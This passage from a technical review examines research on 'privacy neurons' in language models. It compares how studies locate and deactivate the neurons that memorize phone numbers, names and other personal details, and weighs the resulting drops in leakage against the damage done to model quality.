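Wu and colleagues attribute the seesaw to too few known leaks and too few edited neurons. When they located neurons using all 93 memorized numbers, none of the 93 became more exposed, and the count of other numbers that became more exposed fell from 977 to 842. Deactivating more neurons also helped. With just over 10 neurons deactivated, exposure rose for 36 of the 93 numbers and fell for only 25. With about 2,500, it rose for none, but perplexity almost doubled, from 8.83 to 16.74.

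### Shifting activations instead of zeroing them

To limit the damage, APNEAP edits more neurons but shifts each one with a steering vector, which is less destructive than deactivating it. The vector comes from comparing private texts with harmless versions, which can simply be the same texts with zeros in place of the phone number. Wu and colleagues shift each neuron by ten times its average difference in activation between the two versions.

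Suppose one neuron averages 2.0 on the private texts and 1.8 on the harmless ones. The difference is 0.2, so the shift is 2.0, and subtracting it brings the neuron to zero on a typical private text. A second neuron that averages 2.0 on both versions is unchanged, whereas zeroing would have switched it off. If c is the shift, the first neuron's contribution changes from aᵢvᵢ to aᵢvᵢ − cvᵢ. The edit therefore adds the same vector to every text, and the neuron still responds to its input, which it would not do if it were zeroed.

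The published formula adds the shift instead of subtracting it, which would push the neuron further towards its values on private text. Either the formula is misprinted or the method works mainly by disturbing the neurons, as random noise did in the Yale replication.

The following results are for the 93 memorized numbers.

| Neurons edited | Perplexity, zeroing | Exposure, zeroing | Perplexity, shifting | Exposure, shifting |
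|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400+ | 9.87 | 11.85 | 9.92 or 8.92 | 9.23 |
| 1,200+ | – | – | 10.08 | 4.50 |
| 2,500+ | 16.74 | 8.18 | 10.20 | 2.71 |
| 3,500+ | – | – | 10.37 | 1.39 |

Wu and colleagues give two perplexities for shifting about 400 neurons, and with the higher one, shifting has no advantage over zeroing. At 2,500 neurons, shifting is clearly better on both measures. But the lowest exposures may be a sign of damage. A model that Wu and colleagues retrained without private data had an exposure of 3.44 bits, presumably because it could still guess common area codes. A model with lower exposure than this has probably lost some of its general knowledge of phone numbers.

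The evidence that APNEAP prevents the seesaw is weaker. In one table, shifting about 400 neurons raises exposure for none of the 93 numbers, but in another it raises exposure for three. Wu and colleagues also don't report how shifting affects the other 27,357 numbers, which accounted for nearly all the increases after zeroing.

Dong and colleagues independently compared zeroing and shifting in three models. Averaged over six languages, the two methods reduced leakage about equally in each model, to a mean reciprocal rank of 0.51 to 0.53. Zeroing raised perplexity by 8% to 14%, and shifting raised it by 3% to 6%. This supports the claim that shifting does less damage for the same protection.

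Stronger privacy protection can damage a model even without zeroing neurons. The Yale students also tested spectral editing of activations in *SEA privacy* (2025), their account of the replication. It reduced the mean reciprocal rank by 65.6%, about one and a half times as much as APNEAP did, but raised perplexity by 37.5%, compared with 5.2% for APNEAP.

Other researchers change the weights instead of deactivating neurons. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), the edited GPT-J kept nearly the same accuracy and perplexity as the original for most of the PII tested. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) changes a neuron's output vector vᵢ but not its activation. The new vector makes the neuron promote the next memorized word less, while changing its effect on other words as little as possible. In the paper's example,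 zeroing a neuron didn't stop a model from completing the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, but changing the neuron's output vector did. The method isn't specific to PII. The new vector applies wherever the neuron is active, so it can still affect unrelated text.

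## How many privacy neurons are there, where do they sit, and do different kinds of information share them?

Published estimates put privacy neurons at 0.08% to 4.5% of a model. Different studies have found them mainly in the last layers, mainly in the first few, or spread evenly throughout. Much of the range in the estimates arises because researchers count different things and try to reduce leakage by different amounts, but the disagreement about location is harder to explain. The studies agree more closely that neurons selected for some people's details usually also affect other people's details of the same kind.

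### Counts and their denominators

Every count depends on a setting the researchers chose, such as a threshold, a penalty or a fixed number of neurons. The table shows each count as a share of the units the method could have selected. MPNC (multilingual privacy neuron control) is Dong and colleagues' method.

| Method | Model | Neurons selected | Units searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | BERT-base | 200 | 36,864 feed-forward | 0.54% |
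| APNEAP replication | GPT-Neo-1.3B | 759 | 196,608 feed-forward | 0.39% |
| Learned mask | GPT-Neo | Not stated | Attention and feed-forward | Up to 3.5% |
| MPNC, English | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,166 | 458,752 feed-forward | 0.47% |
| MPNC, English | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,919 | 530,432 feed-forward | 0.36% |
| MPNC, English | Llama 3.2 3B | 1,763 | 229,376 feed-forward | 0.77% |
| JEPA-PRUNE, smallest set | Llama 3.2 1B | 125 | 163,840 attention and feed-forward | 0.08% |

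The shares for MPNC are far below the 2.7% to 4.5% that Dong and colleagues report, probably because they counted the entries of the feed-forward output vectors instead of the activations. The total neuron count used for Llama 3.1 8B agrees with Shaaban and Elmahallawy, who report that 9,437 neurons make up 1.6% of that model. This implies a total of about 590,000, which matches 14,336 feed-forward and 4,096 attention neurons in each of 32 layers.

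The learned mask of Chen and colleagues seems to cover many more neurons than the other methods select, though they don't state how many units they searched. If every output of the query, key and value components counts as a neuron, 3.5% would be about 2,260 neurons in the smaller GPT-Neo and about 12,000 in the larger. *SEA privacy* used gradient attribution on the larger GPT-Neo and selected 759 neurons.

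Part of this gap reflects different goals. It took 3.5% to bring recall of personal details close to zero, whereas deactivating 200 neurons in BERT-base left much of the phone numbers' exposure in place.

A neuron count therefore means little without the reduction in leakage from deactivating those neurons. Two experiments each varied the number of deactivated neurons while keeping the model and the secrets the same. One used DEPN on the 93 phone numbers that GPT-2 had memorized, and the other used JEPA-PRUNE on names in Llama 3.2 1B.

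| Model and measure | Neurons deactivated | Share of units | Drop in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, exposure | 10+ | 0.03% | 12% |
| | 200+ | 0.5% | 21% |
| | 400+ | 1.1% | 35% |
| | 2,500+ | 6.8% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy | 125 | 0.08% | 42% |
| | 500 | 0.3% | 53% |
| | 1,000 | 0.6% | 56% |
| | 2,000 | 1.2% | 56% |
| | 4,000 | 2.4% | 72% |

Exposure and accuracy are different scales, so the percentages for the two models aren't comparable. In both models, though, deactivating the first few neurons has a large effect, and later ones add less and less. In GPT-2, deactivating just over 10 neurons lowered average exposure from 18.13 to 15.92 bits, although exposure fell for only 25 of the 93 phone numbers. Those 25 must have lost more than 8 bits each on average, so deactivating a few neurons can greatly reduce exposure for some phone numbers. Wu and colleagues found no point at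 which deactivating more neurons stopped lowering exposure. It was still falling at 2,500 neurons, despite the damage to the model.

Llama 3.2 1B shows a clearer plateau, between 500 and 2,000 neurons. The further drop at 4,000 is probably due to damage to the model, since perplexity had nearly quadrupled. The plateau is the best evidence for a small core of privacy neurons, but it rests on few cases. The intact model picked the right name in 36 of 301 records, and deactivating the first 125 neurons reduced this to 21. Guessing would get about 6 right. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also didn't deactivate 125 random neurons for comparison.

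Larger models may need a smaller share of their neurons deactivated to reduce exposure. Wu and colleagues cut exposure by 34% in a small BERT by deactivating 1.2% of its feed-forward neurons, by 38% in BERT-base with 0.5%, and by 58% in a large BERT with 0.4%. However, the small model's exposure was only 5.10 bits to begin with, so it had memorized little to remove.

### Where the selected neurons are

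The studies disagree more about location than about number.

| Method | Model | Text | Layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | BERT-base, 12 layers | Enron | Mostly 10 to 12 | Not searched |
| APNEAP replication | GPT-Neo-1.3B, 24 layers | Enron | 86% in 2 to 4 | Presumably not searched |
| Learned mask | GPT-Neo | Enron and ECHR | Nearly uniform, with a dip in layer 3 | Smaller share selected than in feed-forward |
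| MPNC | Llama and Qwen, 28 or 32 layers | Synthetic texts about people | Mostly the final layers | Presumably not searched |
| JEPA-PRUNE | Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | ai4privacy | 57% and 74% in the first 16 | 41% and 35% of selected neurons |
| JEPA-PRUNE | Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | ECHR | 78% and 67% in the last 16 | 30% and 28% of selected neurons |

The GPT-Neo results suggest that where privacy neurons appear depends heavily on the method used to find them. Gradient attribution put 86% of them in layers 2 to 4, while the learned mask selected neurons almost evenly from every layer, with fewer from layer 3. Both studies used Enron emails, but Chen and colleagues averaged over several datasets and don't state which size of GPT-Neo their layer counts describe.

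An even spread could also reflect noise. Every gate in the mask starts with the same chance of being open, so a search that closed gates almost at random would select neurons evenly from all layers. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues trained masks on two separate sets of dates and found that the masks overlapped heavily.

The location of the selected neurons also varies with the data. In both Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, JEPA-PRUNE selected mostly early neurons for the synthetic ai4privacy records and mostly late ones for the court records. The peaks for ai4privacy were in layer 1 and layers 10 to 14. For the court records, they were in layers 20 to 23 of Mistral and 26 to 30 of Llama. Shaaban and Elmahallawy conclude that memorized PII has "no fixed network location". Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of text affect the measurement differently.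 The method uses the model's vector at the last token of a record, and the distance between that token and the names may differ between short synthetic texts and passages from court cases.

The model seems to matter less than the dataset, at least in this experiment. Mistral and Llama differ in the exact percentages, but the dataset determines which half of the network has more of the selected neurons.

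The methods probably disagree partly because they measure different things. DEPN measures an effect on the model's output, which may favour the last layers. JEPA-PRUNE measures an effect on the representation of a name that the model has already read, and early layers may do much of the processing that forms this representation.

Late neurons may also help output an answer that the model computed in earlier layers. Dong and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank across layers. The rank began to improve at about layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 15 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, well before the final layers, where most of the selected neurons are. In Qwen2.5-7B, it began to improve only at layer 22 of 28.

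Wu and colleagues also tracked how the locations changed during training. After one epoch, about 40% of the neurons they selected were in BERT-base's top layer. They put the share in the upper layers at 60% after three epochs and 80% after six, with little change by the ninth. They interpret this as privacy neurons clustering as the model memorizes more. The timing fits that interpretation poorly, because they found that the exposure of phone numbers stayed low at first and surged only after the tenth epoch. The shift therefore came before the model memorized the numbers strongly. It may instead reflect BERT learning the style and format of Enron emails during the early epochs.

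JEPA-PRUNE also selects a disproportionate share of attention neurons. They make up 22% of the units it searches in Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but at least 28% of those it selects. In a smaller set of 3,600 neurons from Mistral-7B, attention neurons made up 51%.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy used JEPA-PRUNE to test attention and feed-forward neurons separately. Deactivating 3,600 attention neurons lowered Mistral's accuracy at picking names from 49.17% to 16.94%. Deactivating 3,600 feed-forward neurons lowered it to 11.63%, and deactivating 3,600 neurons drawn from both lowered it to 9.63%. A method that searches only the feed-forward block therefore misses neurons that contribute to leakage. Chen and colleagues found that PII depends mostly on the feed-forward block, but their mask covers different parts of attention from those that JEPA-PRUNE searches, so the two results may not conflict.

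### More secrets, more neurons

If each phone number had its own neurons, protecting more numbers would require deactivating proportionally more neurons. Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on 20, 100 and 1,000 phone numbers in BERT-base.

| Phone numbers | Neurons deactivated | Neurons per number | Exposure before | Exposure after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 37.9% |
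| 100 | 500 | 5 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.5% |

If each phone number depended on ten neurons of its own, protecting 1,000 numbers would mean deactivating 10,000 neurons, more than a quarter of the neurons in BERT-base's feed-forward blocks. Deactivating only two per number would protect little, as in the last row. If instead all phone numbers depended on the same 200 neurons, deactivating those 200 would protect every number, and adding more numbers to the list wouldn't weaken the effect. The results seem more consistent with neurons that each serve one or a few numbers.

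However, the three groups of numbers also differ in how well the model had memorized them. The 1,000 numbers had an average exposure far below the 15 bits that count as memorized, so many of them had probably left little in the model to remove. Their exposure fell by 0.29 bits, even though Wu and colleagues had chosen the neurons for exactly those numbers. In GPT-2, the exposure of unmemorized phone numbers that started at a similar level fell by 0.34 bits after neurons chosen for other people's numbers were deactivated.

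Low starting exposure can't fully explain why exposure fell by only 0.29 bits, because numbers with low exposure can lose much more. In another test on BERT-base, Wu and colleagues grouped phone numbers by how often they occurred in the training data. Exposure for those that occurred fewer than ten times fell from 8.90 to 6.89 bits, a drop of 2.01. Spreading the deactivated neurons over 1,000 people therefore probably did reduce the protection for each person.

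The results for other kinds of data in GPT-2 suggest the same thing, though less clearly. GPT-2 had memorized 3,815 email addresses and 449 personal details from medical reports, into which Wu and colleagues had inserted invented names and ages. DEPN lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 8% for the medical details and by 4% for the larger set of email addresses. But email addresses may be harder to remove, and the paper doesn't state how many neurons the researchers deactivated for each kind of data.

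Names in Llama 3.2 1B show the opposite trend. Shaaban and Elmahallawy varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which determines how many weights fine-tuning can adjust, and higher-rank models memorized more names. They deactivated 1,000 neurons in each model.

| Adapter rank | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.64% | 4.98% | 25% |
| 8 | 11.96% | 5.32% | 56% |
| 16 | 17.94% | 7.31% | 59% |
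| 32 | 29.90% | 10.63% | 64% |

At rank 4, the model identified the right name in 20 of the 301 records before the edit and 15 after it. At rank 32, it identified 90 before and 32 after. If each memorized name depended on its own neurons, editing 1,000 neurons should have removed a smaller share of the names as the model memorized more. It removed a larger share, which suggests that many names depend on the same neurons.

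A better test of scaling would use phone numbers with equal exposure and deactivate the same number of neurons per person in each group, with a random control for each.

### Names, dates and organizations

A privacy neuron might be specific to a kind of information, a language or one person. In papers that describe privacy neurons as "specific", the word usually means specific to a kind of information.

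To compare kinds of information, Chen and colleagues trained separate masks for persons, laws, dates, places and random text. They also split the dates into two subsets and trained a mask on each. Masks for the same category overlapped heavily, masks for different categories overlapped less, and the mask for random text was even more distinct. Chen and colleagues conclude that privacy neurons are specific to categories of PII.

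The masks for the two sets of dates selected many of the same neurons, which suggests that these neurons are more likely to help the model produce dates in general than to be specific to individual dates. Overlap alone doesn't establish what the neurons do. To test that, Chen and colleagues would have had to deactivate the date neurons and check whether the model could still recall names.

Research on ordinary facts has found similar sharing. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* reports that about 1% of neurons contribute significantly to a given piece of knowledge and that facts with similar relations share many of them. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 2 that handle a relation regardless of the entity. They deactivated candidate neurons, compared the effects on facts with the same relation and facts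 with a different one, and concluded that such neurons exist. "The phone number of" is also a relation, so some privacy neurons may be relation-specific.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy ran this kind of test on personal information. They used records that leaked people's names to select 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, then measured how well the edited model could identify other kinds of information.

| Information | Records | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
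|---|---|---|---|
| Person names | 301 | 11.96% | 5.32% |
| Locations | 181 | 15.47% | 13.26% |
| Organizations | 301 | 33.89% | 33.55% |
| Products | 251 | 47.01% | 39.44% |

The edited neurons matter more for some kinds of information than for others. The edit more than halved accuracy for people's names but changed only one answer out of 301 for organizations. The drop for locations amounts to four records. Most of the drop for products comes from fragments of browser descriptions, such as "Mozilla", that an automatic tagger had mislabelled as products.

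The evidence that organizations have their own privacy neurons is weaker. Shaaban and Elmahallawy don't report how well the original model identified organizations before fine-tuning. If it could already infer many of them from context, the 33.89% score for organizations would partly reflect guessing, which deactivating memory neurons shouldn't affect. It would help to select neurons using leaked organizations, deactivate them, and test the model on both organizations and names. If accuracy fell for organizations but not for names, the case for separate neurons would be much stronger.

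The selection procedure may also have favoured neurons that respond to names. The placeholders replaced all the PII in a record, including any organizations, but only some records would have contained an organization, whereas all contained a leaked name. Name neurons therefore had more opportunities to collect votes. All these results concern single neurons. *PATCH* (2025) instead intervenes on circuits, which are sets of connected components, and the kinds of PII may be more or less separate there.

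### Universal and language-specific neurons

Dong and colleagues searched for neurons separately in each of the six languages they used to question the models. They count neurons selected in all six languages as universal, and the other neurons selected for each language as specific to that language.

Most of the neurons are universal, meaning that they appear in the sets for all six languages. They make up 81% to 84% of each language's set in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,754 universal neurons, and each language's set has another 327 to 412 that are labeled "language-specific". That label is somewhat misleading, because the published definition excludes only neurons that all six languages share, so a neuron selected for five languages would count as specific to each of the five.

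The next table gives the drop in MRR after Dong and colleagues deactivated each group. The starting scores were 0.590, 0.627 and 0.685.

| Neurons deactivated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.109 |
| Specific to the language of the question | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Specific to other languages | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.051 |

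Deactivating the universal neurons has the largest effect, but there are four to five times as many of them as there are neurons specific to any one language. Dong and colleagues don't state how many random neurons they deactivated in this experiment. In a separate control, deactivating 2,000 random neurons lowered MRR by less than 0.05, so the universal neurons had at least twice the effect of a larger random set. Deactivating 500 random neurons had less than half the effect of deactivating the neurons specific to the language of the question.

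Comparing those neurons with the ones specific to other languages shows how much the language itself matters. The difference is 0.079 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.051 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only 0.018 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some neurons seem to matter more for one language, though the effect in Llama 3.1 8B is too small to support a firm conclusion from a single experiment.

Language-specific neurons are supposed to explain why DEPN works less well outside English. When Dong and colleagues selected neurons from English texts, deactivating them lowered MRR by 23.2% for English questions and by 10.0% to 13.8% for the other languages. Their fuller results show that this gap depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop was 21% for English and 10% for the other languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were nearly equal, at 19% for English and 17% for the other five languages.

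The explanation also fits poorly with the size of the gap between DEPN and MPNC. By definition, the English set includes every universal neuron, so for a question in Spanish the two methods should differ only in whether they deactivate the 412 neurons specific to English or the 365 specific to Spanish. Yet the MRR for Spanish questions in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.58 after DEPN and 0.44 after MPNC. That gap of 0.14 is far larger than the average difference of 0.018 between deactivating the right and wrong language-specific neurons. Dong and colleagues may have run DEPN with different settings that selected fewer neurons, in which case its weakness outside English might have little to do with language.

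The universal neurons might not store personal records either. Email addresses and phone numbers are written the same way in Spanish and English answers. In Dong and colleagues' published example, the email address is the person's first and last names joined by an underscore, followed by a common domain. Since the question contains the name, a neuron that copies names into email addresses would help produce the address in all six languages. Measuring the effect on jobs alone would be more informative, because a job title has to be translated and doesn't follow from a person's name. Dong and colleagues report leakage separately for jobs, email addresses and phone numbers, but not the effect of deactivation on each.

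### One person's details

Researchers have tested much less directly whether privacy neurons are specific to a single person. A direct test would select neurons using one person's phone number, deactivate them, and check whether other people's numbers remain as easy to extract as before. The privacy-neuron studies instead select neurons for groups of people.

The group results suggest that the selected neurons hold information about many people. In the GPT-2 experiment, deactivating neurons chosen for 22 phone numbers also lowered the exposure of most of the other memorized numbers. Shaaban and Elmahallawy found the same for names. Deactivating 1.6% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons, selected from only 10 leaked records, lowered accuracy on 301 other records from 40.86% to 12.62%. Deactivating random neurons lowered it to 21.59%, and deactivating neurons selected from 100 records lowered it to 8.64%.

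However, the selected set is not unique. The neurons chosen from 50 records overlapped by only about half with those chosen from 100 records that included the same 50, yet accuracy was similar after either edit, at 10.30% and 8.64% respectively. Many neurons may contribute to producing names, so that different selections of them have similar effects. Alternatively, a core of neurons shared by both sets may account for most of the effect, with the rest of each set contributing little.

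A further experiment suggests that the method doesn't need correctly identified names. In Llama 3.2 1B, Shaaban and Elmahallawy chose the guiding records as DEPN does, with an automatic tagger and a test for memorization. Of the 101 names, 29 were the greeting "Dear", which the tagger had mistaken for a name. Deactivating the resulting neurons lowered accuracy to 5.65%, compared with 5.32% for carefully chosen leaks. The records still contained real PII, so the comparison with placeholders could still work.

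None of this rules out neurons specific to one person. A vote across many records would discard them, and a test on other people's details couldn't detect them. Chang and colleagues have run tests on single memorized passages, but not specifically on personal details. Dong and colleagues' dataset would suit such a test because it contains several details about each person. A researcher could select neurons using one person's phone number, edit them, and then test that person's email address and other people's phone numbers. The neurons would be specific to the person if the edit mainly affected the email address, and specific to phone numbers if it mainly affected other people's phone numbers.

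## Can localization methods find neurons whose role is already known?

Localization methods can find only some of the neurons whose role is already known. When researchers store a text in a small set of neurons and then search for those neurons, the best methods find about half. Integrated gradients, the attribution method behind DEPN, finds between 14% and 54%, depending on the model.

Localization methods need to be tested on neurons whose role is already known because nobody knows which neurons in an ordinary model hold a given phone number. Researchers can deactivate the neurons a method selects and measure the effect, but leakage may fall for reasons unrelated to storage. Comparing the selection with another method's would show only whether the two methods agree. Chang and colleagues solved this problem by deciding in advance where the model would store a text.

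### Storing a text in chosen neurons

For their injection benchmark, Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they couldn't have already memorized these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a separate copy of the model, picked 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. A localization method then had to find the chosen neurons, which in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, meant about 520 out of 524,288.

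They tested five methods. "Activations" selects neurons with large activations, weighted by the length of their output vectors. Integrated gradients works much as in DEPN. "Zero-out" deactivates one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. The last two, slimming and hard concrete, learn masks. Hard concrete uses the same random gates that Chen and colleagues used, but uses them to find a small set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the text.

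The table gives the share of the trained neurons that each method found when it selected 0.1% of each layer.

| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zero-out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activations | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
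| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All five methods do far better than chance. But each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had trained, so its score is also the share of its selected neurons that were correct. For integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B, about seven in ten were wrong. Selecting five times as many neurons raised hard concrete's score in the same model to 82.3%, but at least four-fifths of the neurons selected had to be wrong.

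The zero-out results help explain why integrated gradients does poorly in larger models. Zero-out directly measures the effect that integrated gradients estimates, yet the two score about the same, so a more accurate estimate probably would not help. Chang and colleagues also saw no improvement when they used up to 300 gradient steps instead of 20. Masking probably does better because it evaluates many neurons together.

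Ranking neurons across the whole model, as DEPN and APNEAP do, makes the results worse. With 0.5% of neurons selected in GPT-2 XL, integrated gradients found 29.7% of the trained neurons when it chose the same number from every layer, but only 6.0% when it ranked all layers together. Neurons in the lower layers tend to score higher, so a model-wide ranking selects fewer from the other layers. This bias may partly explain why the APNEAP replication found 86% of its privacy neurons in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-Neo, but it can't explain why other studies found them mainly in the last layers.

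Memories spread over more neurons were also harder to find. When Chang and colleagues stored each sentence in 1% of neurons instead of 0.1%, and let the methods select 1%, the score for integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B fell from 29.3% to 12.8%. Some of the missed neurons may not matter, though, because the model may not have needed every neuron that the researchers trained.

### Deleting a text learned in pretraining

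Ordinary training doesn't confine a text to chosen neurons, so Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark from texts that models had memorized in pretraining. They collected 505 texts for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. For the Pythia models, a text qualified if the model, given the first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 almost exactly. Memorization accuracy was nearly 100% before any neurons were deactivated. The researchers then located neurons for one text at a time, deactivated them, and measured accuracy on that text and on all the others.

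The table shows the drop in percentage points after they deactivated 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target text | GPT-2 XL, other texts | Pythia 6.9B, target text | Pythia 6.9B, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
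| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The selected neurons clearly matter more for the target text than for the others. Integrated gradients seems to be the most selective method in Pythia-6.9B, but mainly because deactivating the neurons it selects lowers accuracy less. Deactivating the 0.1% of neurons selected by hard concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target text and 3.8 on the others, which is close to the result for integrated gradients with five times as many neurons.

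These results don't suggest that a passage depends on a handful of neurons. Pythia-6.9B still predicted about 42% of a passage's tokens correctly after 0.5% of its neurons (about 2,500) were deactivated for that passage. The memory is also spread over layers. In GPT-2 XL, deactivating 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers removed more of a text than deactivating the same total number in any single layer except the lowest, where deactivation damaged every text.

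Random deactivation had almost no effect, whereas in Wu and colleagues' BERT experiment it produced about half of the drop in exposure. The different measures probably explain some of this difference. Exposure falls as soon as a few wrong candidates move above the true number in the ranking, while accuracy changes only when a correct token is no longer ranked first.

### Related texts

When deactivating neurons damaged the model's memory of texts other than the target, those texts were often related to it. In GPT-2 XL, deactivating the neurons that hard concrete had identified for one mailing address also greatly reduced the model's memory of other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method failed to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. The address result suggests that removing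 one person's details could damage the model's memory of other people's, as the privacy-neuron studies found for phone numbers and names.

A method may also choose almost arbitrarily among neurons that behave alike. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examined neurons that supposedly signal when a model is about to give a false answer. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with neurons the method left out. When the researchers repeated the search on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of their combined members. JEPA-PRUNE's selections from 50 and 100 records also overlapped by only about half, so privacy neurons may have the same problem.

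### Personal details in known weights

Both of Chang and colleagues' benchmarks use mostly general text. The injected sentences are definitions, and only 7 of GPT-2 XL's 105 memorized texts are contact details, all of them public. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran an injection test with personal information. They divided the records of 1,200 invented people into six groups. The records included email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. Each group had its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the model, and training on its records changed only those weights. They also mixed in ordinary text, and training on that could change all the weights. The resulting models have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

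They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and checked which weights the unlearning methods had changed. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored 0.515, while a method given the right weights in advance scored 0.915. But SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as that method, so its success didn't depend on finding where the model had stored them.

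*LACUNA* doesn't test DEPN or the other privacy-neuron methods, and its current design couldn't test them fairly. The three groups of weights to be forgotten are scattered at random and include about 15% of the weights in nearly every neuron, so no selection of whole neurons could do much better than chance. A suitable test would store the personal details in whole neurons, as Chang and colleagues did with definitions.

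In one of their preliminary results, some methods performed poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same kind, such as two sets of email addresses. One of these methods, AlphaEdit, suppressed both sets almost equally, even though the model had learned them in separate weights. So if removing one person's email address damages another's, that doesn't prove the same weights store both. The edit may be too crude, or it may have disrupted a shared process for producing email addresses.

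### When memorization shares neurons with general ability

Another way to learn about storage is to train a model so that memorized text has its own neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how easily memorized text can be removed from an ordinary model. They trained models on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they added a random string of tokens to each repeated story. Deactivating neurons selected with integrated gradients removed the random strings with little damage but worked less well on the natural stories. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model memorizes natural text partly with neurons that it also uses for general language. They also prove, for a simplified linear network and under certain assumptions, that standard training doesn't separate these two functions.

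Personal details fall between these cases. The last digits of a phone number are almost as arbitrary as a random string, while an email address made from a person's name follows patterns that the model uses elsewhere. Phone numbers may therefore be easier to remove without affecting the model's other outputs, although Ghosal and colleagues didn't test any personal information.

They then tried to force a separation by letting repeated stories update only a reserved set of memorization neurons and all other text update only the remaining neurons. This failed in two ways. The model learned general language more slowly than an ordinary one, presumably because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deactivating the memorization neurons also made it worse at predicting new stories, and this effect grew as training went on. The memorization neurons had been active throughout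 training, so the other neurons had learned to work with their output, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation.

If deactivating privacy neurons raises perplexity, those neurons may have a general function of their own, or other neurons may merely have come to depend on them through co-adaptation. Because of co-adaptation, even a perfect localization method couldn't guarantee that deleting the neurons it finds would be harmless.

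The design that worked better, which gives the paper its name, shares 70% of the feed-forward neurons across all texts. The other 30% are "sinks". Each text activates its own subset of the sinks, the same one every time the text is repeated. Because other texts use a given sink less often, they overwrite less of what it has learned, and the shared neurons can't come to rely on it. After training, the researchers deactivate all the sinks.

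On the children's stories, the resulting model predicted new text about as well as an ordinary one. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorized them, compared with nearly zero for the ordinary model. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mostly on web text, deactivating the sinks closed at least half of the gap between memorized and new stories. So even a model designed to separate memorized text keeps some of it in its shared neurons. The method also depends on recognizing repeated texts during training. It tolerated errors in 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well with errors in half.

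*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) directly tested whether shared structure makes removal more harmful. Six models were trained on Wikipedia, differing in how strongly training separated biology from other subjects, and the same three unlearning methods were applied to each. To keep the rest of the model from depending on the biology neurons, these were sometimes switched off during training on other articles. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one with two of the methods. With the third, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold, and the margins of error overlapped. The training may also have changed other properties of the models, but the experiment is good evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage. However,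 it tested the removal of a whole subject rather than exact strings.

### Memorized errors in arithmetic

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined the overlap more closely in small models. The researchers trained one model on four-digit addition, with wrong answers in 5% of the examples, and another on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", also with some wrong answers. The wrong answers follow no rule, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them.

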